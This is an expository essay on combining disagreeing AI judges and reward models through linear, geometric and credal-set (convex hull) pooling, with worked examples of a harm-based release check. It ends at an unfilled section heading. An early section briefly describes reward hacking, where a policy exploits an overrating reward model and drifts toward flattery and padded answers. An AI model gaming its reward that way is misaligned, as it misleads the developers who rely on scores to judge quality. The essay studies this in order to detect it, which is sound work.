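# Pooling Disagreeing AI Judges and Reward Models as Credal Sets

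## What judges and reward models report, and what a credal set is

Developers of large language models rely on judges to tell good responses from bad ones. A judge here is any evaluator whose verdict counts toward the result: a person, a model trained to give scores, or a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. Judges often disagree, and developers commonly average their scores into one number. The alternative is to keep the judgments separate as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all kept as candidates. Statisticians and philosophers developed the theory of credal sets, mostly without AI in mind. Most of the evidence on AI judges comes from related experiments with groups of reward models and is only partly relevant to the theory.

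### Three kinds of judge

Human raters are the original judges. They supply the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT. A rater typically sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. Even so, raters often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites three earlier studies and puts typical agreement at 60 to 75%, compared with the 50% expected if raters chose at random.

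Human labels are also slow and expensive to collect, so developers use them to train a second kind of judge, the reward model. This is usually a language model with a different output layer, which produces a single number for a prompt and a response instead of the next word. The reward model then scores new responses in place of the human raters.

The third kind is a prompted language model. The developer writes grading instructions, adds the prompt and two responses, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions that tell the model to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, and declare a winner or a tie. The verdict can also be turned into a number, as in *GRAM* (2025), a paper on reward models that generate text, where the language model predicts a label for the pair and the resulting score runs from 0 to 1.

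Prompted judges disagree too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges from three model families on whether citations supported the claims attached to them. On the cases where the judges disagreed, their ranking changed, and no single model reliably matched the human adjudicators' ruling. The paper treats such splits as noise in the training signal, which is the ordinary view, and suggests choosing judges that agree with each other or combining those that don't. Treating the judgments as a credal set starts instead from the idea that the split may be information worth keeping.

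All three kinds of judge also help to evaluate finished models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure as a win rate, which is how often human raters or a judge model prefer one model's responses to another's. But three other uses matter more for pooling, because in those uses the verdict changes what a user gets.

- **Training signal.** The policy, meaning the model in training, writes a response, a judge scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities drift away from those of the model it started as.
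- **Best-of-n sampling.** The policy stays as it is. The system draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.
- **Release check.** A judge scores a finished response, and the system holds it back if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Lambert mentions a version of this for models that estimate, word by word, whether an answer will turn out correct: the system flags the answer if any of the estimates drops too low.

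Training and best-of-n sampling both select for high scores, so they favor responses the judge overrates as well as good ones. Coste and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising, while real quality rises for a while and then often starts to fall. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists several symptoms, including flattery of the user and answers that grow longer without getting better. Disagreement matters because a gap between two reward models' scores can warn that one of them is overrating a bad response, though no such gap appears if both overrate it.

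### What a reward score means

Most reward models rest on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability that a rater prefers A is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by one point, 0.88 when it leads by two, and 0.95 when it leads by three.

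Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of how raters choose. Suppose a rater perceives each response's true reward plus a random error, and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the standard Gumbel distribution), the chance of picking A is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in true rewards. In training, the developer starts from the human choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable, which amounts to minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data.

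A score therefore means nothing on its own. Lambert points out that adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Zeng and colleagues describe the rewards as not unique until someone fixes the reward of one reference response. So if one reward model gives a response 3.2 and another gives it 1.1, those scores don't by themselves show a disagreement. If the models give the rival response 2.2 and 0.1, both predict that raters will choose the first response 73% of the time. Anyone who averages raw scores across reward models, or takes the lowest, has to adjust them to a common baseline first.

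The formula also doesn't measure how much evidence the reward model has for its output. The 0.73 is a forecast of how raters will choose, and Hahami and colleagues stress that a standard reward model attaches no measure of uncertainty to it. Part of the problem is the training data, which records the same label whether a rater is 51% or 99% sure that A is better. Two responses can also get equal scores, and so an output of 0.5, either because people split evenly on hundreds of similar pairs in the training data or because the data contained no similar pairs.

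### Two ways to arrive at 0.5

A standard example of this problem in philosophy uses coins. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias and sees no reason to favour either side also gives heads 0.5.

*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) repeats an argument by the philosopher Henry Kyburg that the second person has claimed too much. If each toss has probability 0.5 of landing heads and the tosses are independent, the number of heads in a million tosses will fall between 498,000 and 502,000 with probability above 0.999. That is correct for the fair coin, but a person with no idea of the coin's bias has no grounds for being nearly certain that the number will fall in that range.

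The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) avoids this problem by representing the first person's belief about heads as the single value 0.5 and the second person's as the whole range from 0 to 1. With that range, the second person is no longer absurdly confident about the million tosses. The probability of landing in the narrow band is now anywhere from 0, if the coin always comes up tails, to just over 0.999, if it is fair.

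Defenders of single probabilities can reasonably reply that the two people already differ in how they would react to evidence. One more head would barely change the probability given by the person who has watched the fair coin land a hundred times, but it would change the other person's a good deal. The encyclopedia accepts that this captures the distinction, but adds that it does not justify preferring a bet on the fair coin, as many people do. For a pipeline of AI judges, the reply has a more practical weakness, because the next stage receives the number 0.5 without any indication of how readily the judge would change it.

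### Credal sets and the numbers they give

A credal set is a set of probability distributions over the same outcomes, none of which the evidence rules out. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Many authors require the set to be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members), as does *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) does not require convexity. Halpern shows that adding the averages and the boundary does not change the lower and upper expectations defined below, so the choice often makes no difference.

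The encyclopedia describes the set as a "credal committee", in which each distribution is one member's opinion. A panel of AI judges is almost literally such a committee. Singh and colleagues make the same connection. They say a set of distributions can express one forecaster's own uncertainty, or it can be the joint report of several forecasters who each gave a precise answer and disagree. We can't tell which from the width of the set. The encyclopedia gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. Their testimony leaves a wide range of probabilities, as does having no witnesses at all.

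Three quantities summarise a credal set.

- The **lower probability** of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it.
- The **upper probability** is the largest. The two are linked: the lower probability of harm equals one minus the upper probability of no harm.
- The **lower expectation** of a quantity, such as the payoff from a decision, is the smallest expected value it has under any distribution in the set. The upper expectation is the largest.

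Halpern illustrates lower and upper probabilities with a bag of 100 marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The color of a randomly drawn marble is uncertain, but the probability of red is known, so its lower and upper probabilities are both 0.3. Blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.7. A ticket that pays $1 if the marble is red therefore has a lower expectation of 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is blue has a lower expectation of $0.

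When there are only two outcomes, harmful and harmless, a closed convex credal set is an interval, and the lower and upper probabilities describe it completely. With three or more outcomes, different credal sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities. Halpern compares two bags of 100 marbles, each marble blue, yellow or another color. One has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow, and the other has exactly as many blue as yellow. Every event has the same lower and upper probability in both. But a bet that wins $1 on blue and loses $1 on yellow has an expected value of exactly zero with the second bag and anywhere from −50 to +50 cents with the first. (Halpern prints −1 and 1 for this range, but the cap of 50 marbles rules those out.) A pipeline that sorts responses into several types of harm and passes on only an interval for each therefore discards part of what its judges reported.

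Machine learning researchers have begun to use credal sets. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) cites work on networks that predict probability bounds directly and on prompting language models for a lower and an upper probability. But a typical reward model or prompted judge still gives one number, so for now the credal set has to be built from the panel's outputs.

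### Three judges and one response

Suppose a chatbot has drafted a response, and three judges estimate the probability that it is harmful as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. Releasing the response is worth +1 if it is harmless and −4 if it is harmful. Withholding it is worth 0. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that each judge's output is a probability of harm. A real pipeline would have to establish this, because some outputs, such as raw Bradley-Terry scores, are not probabilities of harm.

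If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of release is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p,

which is positive only when p is below 0.2.

| | Probability of harm | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.05 | +0.75 |
| Second judge | 0.10 | +0.50 |
| Third judge | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Average of the three | 0.183 | +0.083 |

The response goes out if the pipeline averages the three estimates, and also if it takes a majority vote, which is two to one. But the average is only just under the limit. It would have crossed if the third judge had given an estimate above 0.45, and that judge's estimate of 0.40 is already twice the limit. Once the pipeline has replaced the three estimates with their average, 0.183, no later stage can recover the 0.40.

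The smallest closed convex set that contains all three judgments is the interval from 0.05 to 0.40. Across that set, the expected value of release ranges from −1 to +0.75. The set preserves the objection but doesn't determine whether to release, because the expected value is positive for some probabilities in the set and negative for others. Someone still has to supply a decision rule. An interval this wide also gives the third judge a lot of influence, and if that judge is unreliable, the pipeline has preserved an error.

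So what should the pipeline pass on: 0.183, the interval from 0.05 to 0.40, or something else?

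## What averaging the judges does and what it discards

The figure of 0.183 is a linear pool, which is a weighted arithmetic average of the judges' probabilities. If n judges give an event the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and have weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to one, then

linear pool = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes this kind of averaging as the most common way to combine probability forecasts. The main alternative is the geometric pool. For each outcome, it raises each judge's probability to the power of that judge's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales these products so that they add up to one. For the three judges in the example, with equal weights, the geometric averages are 0.126 for harmful and 0.801 for harmless. These add up to 0.927, so the pooled probability of harm is 0.126 / 0.927, or about 0.136.

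The expected value of releasing the response is +0.32 if the average is 0.136, and +0.083 if it is 0.183. Switching from the average that gives 0.183 to the one that gives 0.136 therefore nearly quadruples the apparent value of release, even though the judges' estimates haven't changed.

### Averaging reward scores is geometric pooling

Developers who average reward scores are already using the geometric pool, whether or not they think of it that way. This is easiest to see with odds, p / (1 − p). When there are only two outcomes, the rescaling step cancels out of the odds, and the pooled odds are the geometric average of the judges' odds. Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary average:

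log-odds of the geometric pool = w₁ × (log-odds of p₁) + … + wₙ × (log-odds of pₙ).

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tests ways of combining language models' forecasts, treats the two calculations as a single method for this reason.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers A to B are the score difference r(A) − r(B). Averaging the reward models' scores therefore averages their log-odds, which gives the geometric pool of their preference probabilities. Averaging the probabilities themselves would give the linear pool.

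Averaging scores and averaging preference probabilities can pick different winners. Suppose one reward model puts A ahead by 4 points and two others put B ahead by 1.5. A's average lead is a third of a point, so the averaged scores favor A with probability 0.58. The three models' preference probabilities for A are 0.98, 0.18 and 0.18, which average 0.45 and so favor B. In the score average, the one large lead for A outweighs the two smaller leads for B.

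The lack of a common baseline does no harm in such a comparison, although it still matters if the average has to clear a fixed threshold. A stretched scale is a problem even here, because a model whose scores spread twice as widely has twice the influence, whether or not that is justified. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that if a source exaggerates its log-odds by a known factor, dividing by that factor corrects the problem.

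### Which average suits which judges

The geometric pool gives a judge with an extreme estimate something close to a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool, because an undesirable outcome can keep a positive probability even when one member gives it zero. In a release check, though, the judge with the veto can just as easily be one that rates harm as very unlikely. If the first judge's estimate of harm were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the linear pool would fall only to 0.167, but the geometric pool would fall to 0.04.

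Tammet and colleagues argue that the right formula depends on what the numbers mean and how the sources are related. The linear pool is correct when exactly one judge's reading of the case applies and each weight is the probability that the corresponding reading is the one that applies. This might be true of an ambiguous request, if each judge has assumed a different meaning. The geometric pool is correct in some other cases, such as when the judges are repeating the same evidence. If the judges have independent evidence and started from the same prior probability of 0.5, their odds should be multiplied, so neither average is correct.

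*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives a version of this last rule for language-model judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the prior probability of harm is 50%, then three verdicts of "harmful" make the odds of harm 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. That is a probability of 0.985, whereas averaging the judges' individual probabilities of 0.8 gives only 0.8.

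Dietrich and List (2014) make the same distinction between shared and private information in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Judges that all read the same response and have no other sources mostly share their information, which favors the geometric pool over multiplication. A judge that can also search the web has private information. Many real panels will have a mix of shared and private information, which the formulas above don't cover.

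The tests on AI systems don't settle the choice. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines language-model judges' distributions over scores, uses a sharpened, weighted form of the geometric pool because it rewards agreement, and reports that this is often stronger than linear pooling. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts from a language-model system, found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. Some benchmarks can't reveal a difference because they only check which side of 0.5 the answer falls on. Tammet and colleagues point out that reports of 0.3 and 0.8 combine to 0.55, 0.57 or 0.63, depending on whether we average them, pool them geometrically or multiply their odds. Such a benchmark would count all three results as "yes".

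### What statisticians ask of a pool

Another way to choose a pooling formula is to list the requirements any reasonable pool should meet and check which formulas meet them. Stewart and Ojea Quintana review the usual requirements in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, and five of them matter here.

- **Unanimity.** If all the judges give the same probabilities for everything, the pool gives them too.
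- **Dependence on the event alone.** The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the judges give that event.
- **Marginalization.** Merging some outcomes into one before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards.
- **Preservation of independence.** If every judge treats two events as unrelated, so does the pool.
- **External Bayesianity.** When new evidence arrives that all the judges interpret alike, it makes no difference whether they update on it before pooling or the pool updates on it afterwards.

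| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | yes | yes |
| Dependence on the event alone | yes | no |
| Marginalization | yes | no |
| Preservation of independence | no | no |
| External Bayesianity | no | yes |

The table leaves aside pools that give all the weight to one judge, which satisfy everything by ignoring everyone else.

In 1981 McConway, and separately Lehrer and Wagner, proved that linear pools are the only ones that calculate each event's pooled probability from only the judges' probabilities for that event, using the same formula for every event. The proof requires at least three mutually exclusive events. McConway also showed that a looser version, in which the formula may vary from event to event, is equivalent to marginalization. Dietrich and List argue that this property is useful in practice because it stops anyone from changing the pooled probability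 of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. But each judge's weight in a linear pool must be the same for every event. A developer can't give a medically trained judge extra weight on medical harms alone, because the pooled probabilities might no longer add up.

The geometric pool fails on marginalization, which Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate in *Opinion Pooling* with two weather forecasters. Both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling over all three outcomes gives "no rain" a probability of just over 0.51 (Elkin and Pettigrew print 0.52), but merging heavy and light rain before pooling gives 0.5. In the same way, splitting "harmful" into several types can change the geometric pool's probability that a response is harmless.

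Neither pool preserves independence in general. Suppose one judge gives a response a 0.1 chance of containing an error and a 0.1 chance of being rude, another gives 0.5 for each, and both treat the two faults as independent. The linear pool gives each fault a probability of 0.3 and both together 0.13, but if the faults were independent, the joint probability would be 0.09. Rudeness is therefore evidence of error under the pooled probabilities, though not under either judge's. Lehrer and Wagner's results imply that no pool can avoid this while keeping the single-formula property, unless it always adopts one judge's probabilities. Dietrich and List doubt that preserving independence is always worthwhile, since some judgments of independence are accidental and don't reflect any view about causes.

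The geometric pool's main attraction is external Bayesianity, which means that updating each judge and then pooling gives the same result as updating the pool directly. Updating multiplies each judge's probability for an outcome by the likelihood of the evidence under that outcome. The geometric pool raises that likelihood to powers that add up to one, which leaves it unchanged. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that under certain regularity conditions no other formula has this property. Genest, McConway and Schervish later described in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* all the formulas that have it when those conditions are relaxed.

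Stewart and Ojea Quintana cite the decision theorist Robert Nau's observation that none of the standard pools satisfies unanimity, marginalization and external Bayesianity together. In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities* (1999), Nau goes further, claiming that a single pooled distribution must either fail to respect unanimity or break the Bayesian rule for updating. This claim is too strong if unanimity means agreement about everything, because the geometric pool then satisfies both conditions. It makes sense if unanimity covers agreement about a single event, as with the forecasters who agreed about "no rain".

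The conflict also requires at least three outcomes, such as different types of harm or grades of quality. On a single yes-or-no question there is nothing to merge, and the geometric pool satisfies all three of Nau's requirements. Stewart and Ojea Quintana avoid the conflict by letting the pool be a set of distributions, the convex hull of the judges' distributions.

### When the order of updating changes the answer

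The linear pool violates external Bayesianity even with two outcomes. Suppose the three judges estimate the probability of harm at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and new evidence is four times as likely if the response is harmful as if it is harmless. Each judge multiplies its odds of harm by four, which moves the estimates to 0.17, 0.31 and 0.73, with an average of 0.40. But if the pipeline averages first and then updates, the pooled estimate moves from 0.183 to 0.47. The geometric pool gives 0.39 in either order.

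The limit is 0.2, so here the system would withhold the response whether it pools or updates first. With weaker evidence, the order can change the decision. If the evidence is only 1.125 times as likely when the response is harmful as when it is not, updating first gives 0.199 and the system releases the response, while pooling first gives 0.202 and the system withholds it.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend the linear pool with a result from the statistician Howard Raiffa. Evidence about the response is also evidence about the judges, so a judge that gave the evidence a higher probability should get more weight afterwards. Raiffa showed that pooling before updating gives the same result as pooling after it if each judge's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave the evidence. In the example with evidence four times as likely under harm, the weights change from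 a third each to 25%, 28% and 47%. The weighted average of the updated estimates is then 0.47, the same as pooling first and then updating.

This is a good answer if each weight stands for the chance that its judge is the right one to trust. It is less convincing if equal weights express a rule that every judge should count equally, which is how a developer might treat human raters from different groups. The answer does not apply to a pipeline that recomputes the average with fixed weights whenever evidence arrives.

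### Split panels and hesitant panels

If two judges give estimates of 0.05 and 0.95, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5. The geometric pool also gives 0.5 for both pairs.

A developer would want to treat these panels differently. If one judge gives harm a probability near 1 and another gives it a probability near 0, one of them may have missed something, and comparing their reasons could reveal it. If every judge gives a middling probability, there is no such conflict to examine, and gathering more evidence about the response may be more useful.

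Whatever the weights, many different panels will have the same pooled probability, because a single number can't represent both the judges' average and how far apart they are.

### The case for averaging

Averaging the judges' scores is a good way to get an accurate number. If n judges make independent, unbiased errors of equal variance, overestimates tend to cancel underestimates, and the variance of the average's error is 1/n of a single judge's. Shared errors reduce that benefit. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed a large literature and concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* adds that more sophisticated methods often do worse than linear pooling because they overfit. These findings come mostly from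 forecasting in other fields, so how well averaging works for reward models has to be tested separately.

One advantage doesn't depend on independent errors. For any set of estimates and any true value,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the judges − average squared distance of the judges from their average.

The last term is zero only when all the judges agree, so whenever they disagree, the squared error of their average estimate is lower than the average of their individual squared errors. If the response in the example is harmful, the true value is 1, the judges' average squared error is 0.691, and the squared error of their average estimate is 0.667. If it is harmless, the figures are 0.058 and 0.034. The difference is 0.024 in both cases, which is the variance of the judges' estimates. The average estimate doesn't retain this information about how much the judges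 disagree.

Elkin and Pettigrew show that only the equally weighted linear pool has this guarantee. The geometric pool's 0.136 is more accurate than 0.183 if the response is harmless, but if the response is harmful, its squared error is 0.747, which is worse than the judges' average squared error. They also report Pettigrew's related result that if a group adopts a single distribution that isn't a weighted average of its members' distributions, there is always some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate.

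The squared-error guarantee is weak because it compares the average with a judge picked at random, not with the best one. In the example, the third judge has a lower squared error than the average if the response is harmful, and the other two do if it is harmless. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates of harm alike, but in the example the loss from releasing a harmful response is four times the gain from releasing a harmless one.

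Trusting judges both separately and on average can also be incoherent. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, considers someone who would adopt either of two forecasters' probabilities on hearing it alone, and would take a weighted average when the two differ. If that person thinks they might differ, no coherent set of probabilities allows both policies. An average can also be lower than the confidence that two opinions together support. Elkin and Pettigrew recount an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Christensen thinks the doctor should become more confident, but any average of the two figures would lower the doctor's confidence or leave it at 97%.

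Philosophers who write about disagreement between peers give a different kind of argument for averaging. Christensen imagines two friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic and saw the same bill, he argues, neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs, so each should move toward the other's answer. This view is called conciliationism. Adam Elga defends a strict version that gives peers' assessments equal weight.

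Thomas Kelly objects that the response to disagreement should depend on all the evidence, including how well it supports each answer. Jennifer Lackey describes a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and concludes that the disagreement shows only that the colleague isn't a peer. Whether AI judges are peers depends at least partly on their track records, which a developer can check using cases with known answers. Conciliationism gives little support to weighting judges equally without such a check.

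Even for true peers, Christensen advises giving $43 and $45 equal credence rather than settling on $44, which neither friend believes. This amounts to a linear pool over the possible answers, and it keeps both of them visible. When the question is only whether a response is harmful, the same pool gives a single probability, which doesn't show that the judges disagreed.

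## Pooling by the convex hull

A developer who uses a linear pool has to choose the judges' weights. The convex hull pool avoids that choice by keeping the result of every possible set of weights. For judges with distributions p₁, …, pₙ, it is the set

{ w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ : no weight is negative and the weights add up to one }.

For the three judges who put the probability of harm at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, the hull pool is the interval from 0.05 to 0.40. Putting all the weight on the first judge gives 0.05, putting it all on the third gives 0.40, and other weights give the values in between. If there are three possible outcomes, such as harmless, mildly harmful and seriously harmful, the three judges' distributions are usually the corners of a triangle, and the hull pool is the whole triangle. If the judges report sets of distributions, Stewart and Ojea Quintana suggest taking the hull of the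 union of those sets.

Elkin and Pettigrew point out that the hull can represent doubt about which weights are correct, which lets it work as a sensitivity check. Suppose the third judge gets some of the weight and the first two split the rest equally. The averaged probability of harm stays below the limit of 0.2 only while the third judge has less than 38% of the weight. With equal weights the third judge has 33%, so a modest change in the weights would reverse the decision to release.

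### Levi's argument from consensus

Isaac Levi gave the main philosophical argument for the hull in *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (1985). He distinguishes the agreement people have when they start a joint inquiry from the agreement they may reach at the end. The hull is a proposal about the starting agreement. Stewart and Ojea Quintana present the argument roughly as follows.

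1. Disagreement alone doesn't oblige anyone to give up an opinion, but it sometimes gives people good reason to investigate together.
2. An investigation that assumes one side's disputed opinion begs the question against the other side. It should start from what the parties share and suspend judgment on the rest.
3. Probability judgments are not true or false in the way that ordinary beliefs are. To suspend judgment between two distributions is to keep both available for calculating expected values.
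4. A single compromise distribution is not something the parties already share. They could only reach it by bargaining, voting or some similar process.
5. Weighted averages of the rival distributions are possible resolutions of the dispute, so suspending judgment means keeping them available too.

The fourth step is convincing in the example. No judge gave the estimate 0.183, but all three put the probability of harm in the range from 0.05 to 0.40.

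The fifth step is harder to defend. No judge gave the estimate 0.25 either, so arguably they all agree in rejecting it, a problem Stewart and Ojea Quintana raise themselves. A consensus that respected every shared rejection would contain only 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. Levi answers that weighted arithmetic averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". But so do geometric averages, and the hull can exclude those, as it does for the two weather forecasters who agreed about "no rain". Levi therefore needs a further reason for preferring arithmetic averages to geometric ones.

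The argument also assumes that an inquiry will follow. A release check that can run a search or call in a human reviewer can use a neutral starting point, but a system that must decide immediately still needs a way to turn the interval into a decision. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that a group might adopt a different compromise, such as a single distribution, for practical purposes.

### Why the order of updating stops mattering

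Their main formal result is that the hull pool satisfies unanimity, dependence on the event alone, marginalization and external Bayesianity. Neither the linear nor the geometric pool satisfies all four. They first had to restate these requirements for sets. For instance, dependence on the event alone means that the pooled range for an event depends only on the probabilities the judges give that event.

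The proof of external Bayesianity uses the same reweighting as Raiffa's defense of the linear pool. Updating a weighted average of the judges' distributions gives a weighted average of their updated distributions, but with new weights. The hull of the updated distributions contains their averages for all weights, so it contains this one. Any new weights also correspond to some old weights, so every average in that hull comes from updating an average in the original hull. Updating the hull therefore gives the same set as updating the judges and then taking their hull.

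Updating the judges' estimates on the earlier evidence, which is four times as likely if the response is harmful, gives a hull from 0.17 to 0.73. Updating every probability in the interval from 0.05 to 0.40 gives the same result. Each point inside the interval updates to a weighted average of the judges' updated estimates, though the weights can change. For example, the midpoint between the first and third judges is 0.225, which updates to 0.54, the average of their updated estimates with weights of 34% and 66% instead of 50% each.

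The proof assumes that the judges agree on how strongly the evidence points to harm and that they all update by Bayes' rule. Both assumptions may not hold when a developer adds the evidence to a prompted judge's instructions and asks again. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove mathematical results and do not test the hull on AI judges.

The requirements are also easier to meet than they look, because a pool can satisfy them without combining anything. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that the list of the judges' distributions, with no averages added, satisfies all of them too. They concede that pooling into a set is, in one sense, declining to aggregate, but reply that people can still reason and make decisions with the set. That reply is fair, though it means the formal results give no reason to think the hull is more accurate than an average.

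### When only one judge has the evidence

The hull pool fails a related requirement called individualwise Bayesianity, under which one judge updating on evidence before pooling should give the same result as updating the whole pool on it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show this failure with two judges who start out identical. Suppose both give harm a probability of 0.10, and one finds evidence that multiplies the odds of harm by four. The hull of their estimates is then the interval from 0.10 to 0.31, but updating the pool would give 0.31 alone.

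They regard this as a strength. Information that only one member has is not yet common ground, so it shouldn't change the group's position as though everyone had accepted it. It still has some effect, because one judge's update can move the ends of the interval in the direction the evidence supports.

For a panel of AI judges, this behavior can waste information. If only the first of the three judges can search the web and it finds the same evidence, its estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.17 and the hull becomes 0.10 to 0.40. If all three judges had used the evidence, the interval would be 0.17 to 0.73. The obvious remedy is to show every judge the search result before pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew similarly argue that asking people for their private evidence may be easier than using a pool designed to extract it from their probabilities.

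### Do the averages belong in the set?

The strongest objection to including the averages is that they bring back the linear pool's failure to preserve independence. Elkin and Wheeler's *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* describes two meteorologists who disagree about tomorrow's rain and about the toss of a biased coin. One gives rain 0.40 and heads 0.20, and the other gives rain 0.55 and heads 0.60. Both treat the coin and the weather as independent, but someone who adopted their equally weighted average and then saw heads would raise the probability of rain from 0.475 to about 0.51.

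Elkin and Pettigrew use a similar pair of forecasters to show how this can lose money. The pair average their probabilities but still treat the coin and the rain as independent. They therefore have two prices for each combination of heads or tails with rain or no rain, one from the averaged joint probabilities and one from multiplying the separate averages. A bookmaker buys a $1,000 ticket from them on each of the four combinations at whichever price is lower, paying $947.50 in total. One ticket must win, so the pair are certain to lose $52.50.

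The meteorologists could avoid the loss by treating the two events as related, as the average implies. Elkin and Wheeler think this is absurd, since the meteorologists would then be willing to pay something to see the coin before forecasting the weather.

But this argument is stronger against a single average than against the hull. If the forecasters sold each ticket only at the highest price the hull supports, they would charge $1,365 for all four and could not lose money. The hull's averages cause a problem only if the decision rule lets someone act on one of them alone.

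Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend the hull with a weaker kind of independence, which they call confirmational irrelevance. If every judge treats one event as irrelevant to another, learning that the first happened leaves the hull's range for the second unchanged. The meteorologists' range for rain stays at 0.40 to 0.55 after the coin toss, even though some of the averages inside it have changed.

The new dependence is sometimes correct. Elkin and Wheeler describe two urns with identical contents: 99 balls of one color and one of the other. One person is sure that red is the common color and another is sure it is white, so each thinks a draw from the first urn reveals nothing about the second. Once they discover their disagreement, a red ball from the first urn is strong evidence that the first person is right. If their opinions are weighted equally, it raises the probability of red from the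 second urn from 0.5 to 0.98. AI judges can differ in the same way. If one judge is lenient about every fault and another is strict, finding one real fault supports the strict judge and makes other faults more likely.

*Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* (Elkin 2021) gives a simpler objection. If we know that a coin's bias toward heads is either 0.6 or 0.7, the hull adds values such as 0.65 that we know to be false. This is right about the bias, but someone who thinks the two biases are equally likely should still give heads a probability of 0.65 on the next toss. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) makes the same kind of point about an urn of 100 balls, where a probability can fall between two possible proportions if chance decided how the urn was filled.

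Averages cause a different problem when people disagree about values as well as probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two friends choosing between a film and an evening at home. One likes nature documentaries, the other likes heist stories, and neither knows which the film is. Each rates the kind they like at +3 and the other at −5, and gives a probability of 3/4 to the film being the kind they like. Both therefore expect +1 from the film and prefer it to staying in, which is worth 0. But if they average their probabilities to 1/2, the film's expected value is −1 by either friend's tastes. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane used such cases to argue against convexity, and Levi replied by rejecting the principle that a group must share its members' unanimous preferences. Dropping the averages is not enough, because the group could still combine one friend's probabilities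 with the other's tastes. A solution that respects unanimous preferences keeps each person's probabilities paired with their own values.

How much the dispute matters depends on the decision rule. Adding the averages doesn't change the lower and upper expectations, so a rule that uses only those gives the same answer for the hull as for the original list, while Levi's rule can give different answers.

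For record keeping, the list is clearly better. Nobody can tell from the interval 0.05 to 0.40 that one judge said 0.10, or how many judges there were. Elkin and Wheeler show that ranges can also hide a dispute about whether two events are related. They add two meteorologists who give the same probabilities for rain and heads as the first two, but who think the events are related, one positively and the other negatively. The ranges for rain, heads, both together, and rain given heads are the same for all four meteorologists as for the original two, so they don't show the new dispute. A developer who stores the judges' full outputs can calculate the hull later.

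### Prices that no judge would reject

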